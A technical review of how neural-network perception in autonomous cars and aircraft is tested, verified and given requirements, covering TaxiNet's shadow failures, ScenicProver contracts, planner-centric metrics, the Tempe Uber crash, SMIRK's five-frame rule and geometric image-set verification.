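*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes the testing, diagnosis and retraining of TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on the ground. Boeing gave the network to researchers at Berkeley without telling them which images it was trained on. The researchers described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, drew scenes from the Scenic program, ran them in the flight simulator X-Plane and scored the results.

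The scenes varied in the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Many tests began further out, by up to 8 metres, so the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

Random sampling found failures without an optimiser. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft broke the requirement 45% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The team then repeated failing runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors caused the failures, not the controller.

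The researchers found the causes by plotting the scores against each parameter. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the markings. It also did worse on clear afternoons than on cloudy ones. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, which would be impossible on a real runway, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

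They then trained new versions on the same number of images as the original:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

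The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway. Adding data to an existing network had even less predictable results. When the team trained the random-scene version on 20% more images, all from the crossing, its success rate dropped from 82% to 73%. Adding the same number of random scenes instead raised it to 85%. Counterexamples are useful for diagnosis, but retraining on them can make a network worse.

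Developers can learn from the study which conditions to put into the network's requirements, such as the aircraft's own shadow or a crossing runway. To find out how large an error the controller could tolerate in those conditions, they would also need something like the rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived from the controller.

### Combining tests with proofs

Random testing treats the system as a single block, so any change to the network invalidates the earlier runs. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each component a contract and combines the evidence for all of them. Some contracts have a proof checked by the program Lean, some rest on simulated tests, and others are assumptions with a stated probability.

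In their example, a car measures the distance to the vehicle in front with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. Under one contract, the median is accurate to within a given error. Under the others, the controller brakes fully when the reported distance is too short, and full braking slows the car by a given amount. A proof in Lean shows that the car keeps its distance if all the contracts hold.

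The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the vehicle in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so in clear air. If both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within the permitted error, so the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. This argument covers 35% of the simulated scenes without testing, so the computer can spend all its time on the other 65%. After eight hours, Vin and colleagues could show with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a whole. The combined method exceeded 91.55% within 15 minutes.

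A bound of 94.59% still allows a failure in about one run in 18. More testing can't raise the bound above 99%, because the brakes are only assumed to perform as stated in at least 99% of cases. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the bound was 99.81%. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, whereas the braking proofs had taken people significant time.

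ScenicProver checks a derivation that engineers have already worked out. Engineers have to choose the contracts and the permitted distance error themselves, and Vin and colleagues leave generating contracts automatically to future work. The example contains no neural network, since the simulated camera reports the true distance plus random noise.

### Replacing the network with its errors

Such a substitute is a simple *perception error model*. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes this kind of model as one module that replaces both the sensor and the network and reproduces their errors. The simulator supplies the true list of objects, and the model deletes, shifts or delays some of them before the planner receives the list. Engineers can then increase one kind of error until crashes begin, which for the gently braking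 car happens at the fifth missed frame in a row.

In *Simulation-Based Elicitation of Accuracy Requirements for the Environmental Perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Philipp, Qian and colleagues ran simulations of a planner that had driven a test car in Hamburg. They varied the errors in tracking and locating an oncoming vehicle. The combinations of errors with which the car stayed safe formed a *safety envelope*, and its edge gave the accuracy requirement. They consider the method useful for deriving a first set of measurable requirements.

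A fuller version lets the error change at every time step. In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues propose looking for all the error sequences that leave the self-driving car safe in a given scenario. There are far too many sequences to try them all. Ten seconds at ten frames a second, with errors in two directions for a single perceived vehicle, gives 200 error values, and if each can take ten levels, there are 10²⁰⁰ combinations. Singh and colleagues suggest ruling out impossible errors, such as a car in the sky, and concentrating on objects that might collide with the self-driving car. A simulator that doesn't render images could also run a ten-second scenario in a few milliseconds.

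They also suggest finding the largest tolerable error at each time step with the errors at all other steps set to zero. This is a sensible way to limit the search, but the results can't serve as requirements. The gently braking car can safely miss the pedestrian in any single frame, so requirements derived one frame at a time would permit a miss in every frame.

Singh and colleagues would turn the safe sequences into requirements by dividing the surroundings into zones in front of the car, behind it and at its sides. In each zone, the network must give every object within a certain radius the right label and a box that sufficiently overlaps the true one. *CODEI* (2025) instead derives the relevant positions from the planner. It records which possible collisions the planner checks for in simulation, then works out where another road user could start and still end up in one of them. The perception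 system must be able to detect objects at those starting positions.

Some kinds of perception error are much more dangerous than others. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with perception errors. Missed objects, blind areas, phantom objects, delays and errors that gradually rotated objects' positions all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Errors that gradually shifted positions in a straight line did not, but they significantly reduced the smallest distance to other vehicles, an effect that counting only collisions would have missed.

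An error model is only useful if it reproduces the network's mistakes. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some models alter only objects that really exist, so they cannot produce phantom ones. Other models learn from recorded data how errors persist over time, which the crash-rate calculations leave out by assuming that errors are independent.

As with perception contracts, the requirements hold for only one version of the planner. *Between environmental perception and decision-making* (Philipp, 2024) derives them for a given decision-making module in particular scenarios.

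### Scoring errors by their effect on driving

Simulating the whole loop can be slow. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues needed three days to test one detector in the simulator CARLA but only about four minutes to calculate its scores from recorded data. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that, unlike average precision, reflect an error's effect on driving. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) points out that two detected boxes can overlap the true box equally well and still lead to very different outcomes. For instance, a box half a metre too close makes the car brake early, while one half a metre too far away makes it brake late.

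One approach is to count only objects the car might hit. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the safe-distance formulas of RSS to mark out zones around the car and penalises missed objects inside them. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate a single distance for a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road. The car needs 12 metres to brake and 4 metres for processing, and its length and a margin add 6 metres. A pedestrian 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall in their images, so they separately score clearly visible pedestrians of at least that height. The usual test set for this task can leave out people standing directly in front of the car.

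The derivation is short and easy to follow, but the result changes quickly with speed. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 metres, and the height limit falls to about 93 pixels.

*Planner-centric* metrics compare what a planner would do with the true objects and with the detected ones. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced the best-known of these, the planning KL-divergence (PKL):

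PKL = Σ D( p(future position | true objects) ‖ p(future position | detected objects) )

Here p is the planner's probability distribution over where the car will be, and D measures how much two distributions differ. The sum runs over the next few moments. If the detector's errors leave the plan unchanged, PKL is zero.

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, rescored the entries in a detection contest based on nuScenes, a set of urban driving recordings. PKL and mean average precision (mAP) ranked the full field almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among the detectors with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47, so the two scores often disagreed about which of the best detectors was better. Their figures for two lidar detectors, Noah and MEGVII, show some of the differences:

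| Scenes | mAP, Noah | mAP, MEGVII | PKL, Noah | PKL, MEGVII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100 to 110 objects | 0.71 | 0.58 | 2.38 | 1.98 |

A higher mAP is better, as is a lower PKL. Noah is more accurate in all three rows, but in the crowded scenes its errors affect the plan more than the other detector's. This reversal may be chance, because it comes from 42 samples and the order switches back in scenes with slightly more objects. The two metrics differ more clearly at night, when both detectors are less accurate but their errors affect the plan less, perhaps because there are fewer road users to plan around.

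PKL measures a change of plan, though, and not a crash. Schreier and colleagues tested how well such scores predict real outcomes in the simulator. They put 16 detectors, two versions each of eight designs, into the same simulated car and compared their scores with the number of collisions:

| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, with nearby objects weighted more | 0.955 |
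| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 |

The two planner-centric scores did worst, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. One likely reason is that they average over all frames, so a few dangerous errors have little effect on the score when most changes of plan are harmless. With only 16 detectors, the 95% interval around 0.770 runs from about 0.44 to 0.92, and another planner might produce a different order. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) notes that a score based on a trained planner also depends on the data and randomness in its training. For now, weighting errors by distance looks like the safer choice for a quick comparison, followed by full simulations for the detectors that score best.

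### Simulated and real images

A network may fail on a rendered image because of a flaw in the rendering, or pass because the image lacks a detail that would confuse it on the road. Vin and colleagues state that their test results apply to the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Error models don't need rendered images, but engineers who use them need real recordings to find out which errors the network makes.

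*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compared 10,782 simulated scenarios with a much smaller set of tests with a physical vehicle. The vehicle's perception deteriorated in roughly the way the simulations had suggested. This kind of agreement helps engineers decide which conditions to worry about, but to set a numerical limit, they also need the simulated fog to reduce detection by the same amount as real fog of the same density.

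Failures in simulation are easier to confirm than passes. Boeing could check the shadow problem with only some pictures from a real runway on a sunny afternoon. If the simulated aircraft had passed every test, Boeing would still have needed real images across the full range of light and weather.

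## Requirements that span many frames

The gently braking car can miss a pedestrian 30 metres ahead in four consecutive frames and still stop, but a fifth miss leads to a collision. Testing single frames can't distinguish four consecutive misses from five, so the requirement has to cover a sequence. The tracker partly determines which sequences are tolerable.

A typical tracker predicts where each known object should appear next and looks for a new box near that position. If there is none, it uses the prediction for a while and then deletes the object. To filter out brief false detections, it reports a new object only after several matching boxes. Suppose it reports an object after three boxes in a row and deletes it at the fifth consecutive miss. A single missed frame then has almost no effect. A run of ten misses removes a pedestrian from the planner's list for eight frames, because the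 tracker deletes the pedestrian at the fifth miss and reports them again only at the third new box. A false detection that lasts three frames creates a phantom object that lasts five.

The tracker also delays the first report by two frames because it waits for three boxes. The gently braking car had four frames to spare, so it can now miss a newly visible pedestrian in at most two.

### Misses that follow misses

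Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability that it misses five in a row, starting at a given frame, is 0.05⁵, or 3.1×10⁻⁷. If each miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9⁴, or 0.033, about 100,000 times higher. At ten frames a second, with a pedestrian always in view, a run of five or more misses would begin about every 94 hours in the first case and every 30 seconds in the second.

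Both detectors have the same miss rate, so the requirement also needs a limit on how often one miss follows another. If the probability of five misses in a row has to stay below one in 100,000, and a detector has a 5% miss rate, the probability that it misses again right after a miss can be at most 0.12. Engineers can measure this on recorded drives, as long as they keep the frames in order.

Even this model is too optimistic about unusual pedestrians, because it assumes that every run of misses eventually ends. If the detector never recognises 5% of pedestrians, a run of fifty misses is as likely as a run of five. Rules that require detection in 95% of frames, or fewer than 14 misses in 55 frames, limit the number of misses but not their order. The York lane-centring study's limit of 143 frames, however, applies to consecutive frames.

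### The crash in Tempe

Errors other than misses also matter over time. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows that the car's system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 72 km/h. The system classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never predicted her path correctly.

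The changes of class were part of the reason, because each time the class changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Without that history it had no measured speed for her, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary while she was walking across the road. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the design also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

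The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Uber had programmed it to delay its emergency response by one second in case the alarm was false. The design also ruled out emergency braking that would only soften a collision, and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at a phone.

A rough calculation shows how much braking distance the delays took away. At 72 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. The woman was about 110 metres away when the system first detected her. At 1.2 seconds before the impact she was about 23 metres away, slightly too close for the car to stop in time, but full braking from there would have cut the impact speed to about 20 km/h.

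*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, by Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), uses the crash to motivate the requirement that the system give every new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In Tempe, this deadline would have passed 4.6 seconds before the impact, and the class kept changing after that. If Uber had checked recordings of earlier test drives against this requirement, it would probably have found the same fault before anyone was hurt.

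A requirement to detect every object in each frame would not have caught the problem, because the system did detect her. A limit on classification errors per frame would have counted some of the mistakes, but it is a poor measure of whether the system can predict her path. A system that labels the woman a bicyclist in every frame is always wrong, but it keeps her history and can predict her path. A system that mislabels her in every tenth frame, once per second, is 90% accurate but never has more than nine frames of history.

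The requirement on classes matters so much only because Uber's path predictor discarded an object's previous positions when its class changed. If the predictor had kept them, the same network would have been much less dangerous.

### Writing the requirements as formulas

Signal temporal logic, which engineers use to score simulated drives, works on a fixed list of signals such as speed and distance, but a camera may show two pedestrians in one frame and nine in the next. *PerceMon* (2021), a tool that monitors perception while a system is running, therefore builds on *Timed Quality Temporal Logic* (TQTL). This logic can refer to "every object in this frame" and mark a moment to compare it with later ones. *Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic* (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduced, adds geometry. It treats each bounding box as a set of points, so a formula can test whether two boxes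 overlap and by how much.

One of their requirements concerns persistence: each object in a frame must also exist in the next two frames, provided that these come within one second. In slightly simplified notation:

G ∀a@x G( (n − nₓ ≤ 2 and t − tₓ ≤ 1) ⟹ ∃b (b = a) )

G means "always". The part ∀a@x applies to every object a in the current frame and stores the frame's number nₓ and time tₓ. The second G covers every frame from there on, with n and t as that frame's number and time. In each of these frames where both limits hold, some object b must have the same identifier as a. The published formula has an extra condition that restricts it to objects that were not in the previous frame. It would therefore accept a recording in which a pedestrian vanishes after ten seconds in view, which the English wording rules out.

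A second formula combines two requirements, one on class and one on position. An object must keep its class, and for three frames its box must share at least a tenth of its area with the original box.

G ∀a@x G ∀b( (b = a and 1 ≤ n − nₓ ≤ 3) ⟹ (class(b) = class(a) and area(a ∩ b) ≥ 0.1 × area(b)) )

Here *a* has its class and box from the stored frame, and *b* has those from the current frame. The formula is false if an object's box jumps across the image or its class changes from cyclist to pedestrian.

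Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran six frames from the KITTI driving recordings through a detector called SqueezeDet. Within 0.2 seconds, the class of object 2 changes from cyclist to pedestrian and back twice. Object 4, a pedestrian, is missing from the second frame, which violates the persistence rule. The detector still found this person, but it missed the original object 3, so the person was numbered 3 instead. As a result, object 3 appears to jump about 355 pixels to the right. The formulas show that something is wrong, but not whether the detector or the numbering caused it.

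A single-frame detector doesn't assign identifiers to objects, so a requirement that refers to them can't be a property of the network alone. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest replacing "same identifier" with "same class and overlapping box". The requirement then no longer needs a tracker, but two pedestrians who pass close to each other can count as one.

#### Errors in the labels

The same checks work on labels made by people. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule that an object may not suddenly disappear in the middle of the picture unless another object hides it. They used this rule to check which cars the KITTI labels mark as "largely occluded", and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the program took less than two seconds to find three suspicious labels.

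Another example comes from the nuScenes recordings, where a car is visible in the camera image but has no label in the lidar data until the following frame. This breaks a rule that an approaching car must already have existed one frame earlier.

None of these checks needed a second, correct set of labels. That makes them cheap, but it also creates a large gap. Both formulas above begin with "every object" in the output, so a detector that never reports anything satisfies them perfectly. To limit misses, the formula has to range over the pedestrians who are really there:

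G ∀a( close(a) ⟹ F[0,4] detected(a) )

Now a stands for a true pedestrian, close(a) means that the pedestrian is in the car's path and within the relevant distance, and F[0,4] means "in this frame or one of the next four". The formula forbids five misses in a row, which is the limit for the gently braking car without a tracker. Checking it requires recordings with pedestrians' true positions, and the 4 still has to be derived from the car's braking. The one second and the tenth of a box in the other formulas are not derived from a particular car's braking or steering.

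Checking long recordings can also be slow. Some STPL formulas are impractical to evaluate, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted class that can be evaluated in polynomial time.

### SMIRK's five-frame rule

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car on an empty country road, with at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its complete safety case. When radar shows a collision with an object is less than four seconds away, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" with a second network then rejects images that don't resemble the training data, so the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

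Borg and colleagues adapted the rule of at most one miss in five frames from the earlier study of pedestrian crossings. They made it more precise: in 99% of all sequences of five consecutive frames, at ten frames a second, the system must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once. The rule now applies to every window of five frames, not to an average over a drive. On the final test data, they measured the following within 80 metres:

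| | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| False detections per 100 images (limit 0.1) | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Windows with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| The same, if misses were independent | 0.002% | 0.37% |

The last row is not from the safety case but follows from the miss rates, which are about 0.14% and 2.0%.

As written, the rule allows only 1% of windows to fail, and the complete SMIRK system exceeds that limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets the rule because they test it against a limit of 3%. The network alone stays below 1% but produces twice as many false detections as another requirement permits, so on these data neither version meets both requirements as written.

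With the network alone, bad windows are about 70 times as common as they would be if frames were independent. With the safety cage, they are about six times as common. Pedestrians cut off by the edge of the picture account for 165 of the network's misses in the test, although they appear in only 1,031 of 208,884 images. This may explain the network's bad windows, because somebody who walks into view is cut off for several frames in a row. The bad windows with the safety cage may have a different cause, since one simulated figure, a male construction worker, accounts for 92% of the misses the cage adds across the whole test set.

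The safety cage also makes errors persist, because it is designed to keep rejecting an object after the first rejection, whatever later frames show. A single wrong rejection can therefore make SMIRK ignore a pedestrian for the rest of the approach.

The 1% tolerance is also a problem. If all approaches are equally long, a system satisfies the rule even if it completely misses one pedestrian in every hundred, as long as it always detects the others. A safer rule would count approaches instead of windows, and set a separate limit on how many approaches may contain a dangerous run.

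#### What the brakes would allow

The five-frame rule doesn't follow from how SMIRK brakes. The system can start braking after a single positive image, so each extra miss costs a tenth of a second. For a stationary pedestrian at distance d and a car at speed v that brakes at rate a, the tolerable number of misses at the start is:

(d − v²/2a) / (0.1 × v), rounded down

At 70 km/h, the car travels 78 metres in four seconds, which is close to the 80 metres in the requirement. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it could miss the pedestrian in 27 consecutive frames from that distance and still stop in time. From 30 metres it could miss 3, and from 20 metres it can't stop in time even with perfect perception. The rule of one miss in five is therefore stricter than necessary at long range, and at short range it doesn't limit the errors that matter.

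In the system tests, SMIRK began to brake at the first possible frame in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away in one and 20 metres away in the other. Perception errors didn't cause these collisions, so no requirement on the network could have prevented them.

### Proofs over image sequences

Testing a rule over five frames is hardly more difficult than testing one frame, because a program can count the misses. Proving the rule is much harder, because the input is now a sequence of images and the verifier has to consider every permitted combination of them. SMIRK's camera produces 752 by 480 pixels in three colours, or about 1.1 million numbers per frame and 5.4 million for five frames. The five-frame input is 36 times as large as the input to the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

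The verifier also needs a description of how the frames are related. Suppose that each of five images may change a little, independently of the others, and that the network must detect the pedestrian in at least one of them. If every image has some permitted change that causes a miss, those changes form a permitted sequence of five misses. The proof can therefore succeed only if, for at least one image, the network detects the pedestrian under every permitted change. When the images change independently, the five-frame requirement is thus no easier to satisfy than the single-frame property for the best of the five images.

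Frames in a real sequence are correlated. The same fog covers all five, and the pedestrian appears slightly larger in each frame than in the last. A proof that uses these correlations can exclude impossible sequences, so it may succeed where the single-frame proof fails. One way to represent them is with a learned image generator that produces each frame from the car's state, like the one Akinwande and colleagues used for emergency braking.

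Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a verifier that can represent such links. It describes a set of videos as:

{ c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … : Pα ≤ q }

Here c is the original video, each vᵢ is a pattern of change with the same size as the video, and the inequalities limit how strongly each pattern may appear. If v₁ brightens every pixel of every frame equally, one number α₁ describes a change in lighting across the whole sequence. Letting the pixels vary independently requires one pattern for each pixel in each frame.

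NNV3 passes this set through the network layer by layer and can certify that a video classifier gives the same answer for every video in it. When the calculation is too large, the tool can sample videos from the set and give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The property is local robustness, applied to a video clip instead of a single image. NNV3's list of supported networks includes video classifiers, recurrent networks and neural network controllers, but not object trackers.

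Bounding a network's outputs is computationally demanding even for single images. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) takes about three seconds on average to bound a network's outputs for 32-by-32-pixel colour images, after removing 90% of the neurons from the calculation. Five frames from SMIRK's camera contain about 1,760 times as many input values, and SMIRK's detector is a larger network.

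Some detectors take several frames at once, which makes them more like the video classifiers that NNV3 handles. In *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025), a version that used seven adjacent frames was the most accurate on recordings of crowds. Such a detector still needs requirements over time. If it runs on every new frame, each input shares six of its seven frames with the next, so one confusing image can affect seven outputs in a row.

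For a detector followed by a tracker, the proof must also include the tracker's stored state: the number of misses so far, each object's estimated position and speed, and which box belongs to which object. The miss counters are easy to model. For the tracker described above, a verifier needs to distinguish only a few counter values per object to prove that the tracker keeps its record of a known pedestrian through four misses. The network then needs a separate limit on consecutive misses, which engineers can test on recorded approaches. Matching boxes to objects is harder to model because the number of possible pairings grows quickly in a crowd. A wrong pairing can also hide a miss, since a box around one pedestrian may cause the tracker to keep its record of another.

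## Translating conditions in the world into sets of images

Suppose a detector must find every pedestrian within 50 metres. No formula defines the set of images that show such a pedestrian, so a verifier can't check the requirement. For the same reason, engineers can't prove that a network conforms to its perception contract.

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, define exactly what is missing. Let S be the relevant states of the world, and let g(s) be the set of images that a camera could take in state s. The inputs that matter are:

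X = { p : p ∈ g(s) for some s in S }

If λ(s) is the quantity that the network should report, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the correct answers for an image p are:

correct(p) = { λ(s) : s in S and p ∈ g(s) }

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to write down g for a city street. Neither definition therefore gives a program anything to compute. In practice, people judge pictures by eye instead. A person can say whether one photograph shows a pedestrian, but a verifier needs a description of all such photographs. Adding fog to a labelled photograph avoids part of the problem, but covers only variations of that photograph.

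Researchers have tried three substitutes: calculating images from geometry, training a network to recognise the condition, and training a network to generate the images.

### A bar in one row of pixels

A camera with a single row of 16 pixels can illustrate the geometric method. It points straight at the centre of a bright bar, 0.6 metres wide, against a black background. Its focal length is 100 pixel widths, so an object W metres wide at a distance of d metres appears 100 × W/d pixels wide. The bar therefore covers s = 30/d pixels on each side of the centre of the image.

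A pixel's brightness is the share of it that the bar covers. For the kth pixel from the centre, on either side:

brightness = min(1, max(0, s − (k − 1)))

As the distance grows from 10 to 12 metres, s falls from 3 to 2.5. The two innermost pixels on each side stay fully bright, the third has a brightness of t = s − 2, and the others are black. The condition "a bar between 10 and 12 metres away" has become this set of images:

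(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, t, 1, 1, 1, 1, t, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with 0.5 ≤ t ≤ 1

Suppose that a network N reports the distance, and that the controller can tolerate an overestimate of at most 1 metre. The simplest query gives each pixel its own range and compares the output with the shortest true distance, 10 metres:

for all a, b between 0.5 and 1: N(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, a, 1, 1, 1, 1, b, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) ≤ 11

Even a perfect network fails this query, because it correctly outputs 12 metres for the farthest bar. Engineers can fix this by splitting the range of distances. For bars between 10 and 10.5 metres away, a and b lie between 0.857 and 1. The limit is still 11 metres, which an accurate network can meet. Three more queries cover the distances up to 12 metres.

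Separate ranges also include images that the camera could never take. A centred bar always gives a = b, but the query includes images where they differ. The problem gets worse if the bar can be up to 0.1 metres off centre. The third and fourth pixels on each side can then take any value from 0 to 1, so the query includes a bar with a black gap in it. If the network gives a wrong answer for that impossible image, the proof fails.

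A better query puts the camera formula in front of the network. The brightness of the kth pixel also equals max(0, s − (k − 1)) − max(0, s − k), and max(0, ·) is the operation performed by a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of artificial neuron. The camera thus becomes an extra layer R with weights set by hand:

for all s between 2.857 and 3: N(R(s)) ≤ 11

Both edge pixels now depend on the same s, which rules out the impossible images.

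The calculation relies on knowing the bar's width. If the width could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7 metres, a bar covering three pixels on each side could be anywhere from 8.3 to 11.7 metres away, and no network could determine the actual distance from this image. The same problem arises with pedestrians, who, unlike stop signs, don't come in standard sizes.

### Calculating images from geometry

Yang and Rinard simulated a scene with a road, three painted lines and a black sky. The camera could move about 2 metres to either side and turn by up to 60 degrees. They divided these positions and angles into 960,000 cells. For each cell, they calculated a separate range for every pixel and used these ranges to bound the network's output.

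They proved that the network's position error is at most about 63 centimetres and its angle error at most 7.1 degrees. For 99% of the cells, the bound on the position error is below about 13 centimetres. The largest errors they found by sampling were about 46 centimetres and 4.1 degrees, so the proved bounds are not excessively cautious.

Such a result could complete the derivation for the lane-keeping car discussed earlier. Its controller tolerated position errors of up to 70 centimetres everywhere with k = 1, but only 50 centimetres with k = 0.5. A proved limit of 63 centimetres would therefore be enough to establish conformance for k = 1 but not for k = 0.5, provided the real road looked exactly like the simulated one.

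*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) puts the camera formula in front of a network that lands an aircraft. It models the runway as two lines, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and each pixel as either on or off. Perspective requires division by distance, which ReLU neurons can't do exactly. The bar example avoids the division by using s instead of d. *NNLander-VeriF* similarly describes the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. A pixel is on if the line crosses one of its four edges, which ReLU neurons can check.

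This takes 68 neurons per pixel for each line, or 17,408 neurons per line for an image of 16 by 16 pixels. The landing network itself has only 256 neurons in its two hidden layers.

They also derive the output condition from the aircraft's motion. They divide the states into small regions and calculate how far the network's command may differ from its command at the centre of a region without the aircraft entering an unsafe state. The result is 1.1 radians per second, which gives this query for each region:

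for all states z in the region: |N(R(z)) − N(R(centre))| ≤ 1.1

This resembles local robustness, but here the set of images comes from the runway's geometry and the tolerance from the aircraft's motion. PeregriNN, an existing verifier, took an average of 76 seconds per region, so checking all 4,096 regions would take about three and a half days. The safety analysis covers only the next 20 steps, or two seconds of flight, and the camera model does not include noise.

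Scenes with several moving parts need a more flexible model. Estornell and colleagues divide the picture into objects, such as the two arms of a simulated robot, and specify how each one moves or rotates as the state changes. For each pixel, they calculate lower and upper limits on its value that vary linearly with this movement, then combine the objects into one picture. A verifier uses the limits to bound the network's command and the next state, and repeats the process for later steps. The method handled colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, although the bounds became looser with each step. It requires engineers to separate the scene into known objects, which is much harder on a street than in a simulator.

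Peper and colleagues object that detailed models of particular cameras have limited expressiveness and do not generalise to real systems. This objection is strong for pedestrians but weaker for runway markings and traffic signs, which have standard shapes. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) extended the landing work to such flat objects. They used the camera model to train networks that estimate the camera's position with a guaranteed maximum error, and tested one on real images of a traffic sign.

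The guarantee allows for a limited number of wrong pixels and for other objects in the picture. It requires positions that produce the same image to be close together. It also requires the whole sign to be visible, which a branch across the sign could prevent.

Engineers can also use the geometry in reverse, calculating distance from an image while the vehicle is moving. If the bar's edge pixel has a brightness of 0.7, give or take 0.1, the bar must be between 10.7 and 11.5 metres away. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, do this for a camera's full position and orientation. They calculate in advance which pixels a sign could switch on from each small range of positions. When an image arrives, they discard the ranges that could not have produced it and narrow down the rest. The resulting set contains the true position as long as the noise stays within the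 assumed limit, and it gives the controller an error bound for each image without requiring proofs about a separate perception network.

### Recognising a condition from hidden layers

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) avoids modelling the camera. It studies an Audi network that takes a camera image and suggests the next point for the car to drive to. One requirement was that the network must never suggest steering far left when the road bends strongly right. People can label images of right-hand bends, but can't describe them as a set of pixel values.

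Cheng and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to recognise such bends. Its input is not the image but the values of the neurons in one of the Audi network's last hidden layers. If v is the list of these values, r the recogniser and u the Audi network's remaining layers, the query becomes:

for all v in V: r(v) = "right bend" ⟹ u(v) ≠ "far left"

The verifier can now ignore the pixels and all the earlier layers. This is sound as long as V contains every list of values that an image can produce, because then if no list in V breaks the rule, no image can break it.

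V is hard to choose. If it contains every conceivable list of values, the verifier will usually find a violation that no real image would cause. Cheng and colleagues instead record the smallest and largest value of each neuron on the training images. Where these ranges are too loose, they also record the differences between neighbouring neurons. A monitor in the car then has to warn when an image produces values outside the recorded limits, because the proof doesn't apply to that image.

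It also assumes that the recogniser is always right. If the recogniser mistakes a straight road for a right bend, the verifier only checks more cases than necessary. But if it misses a real bend, the proof doesn't cover that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on the recogniser's training images.

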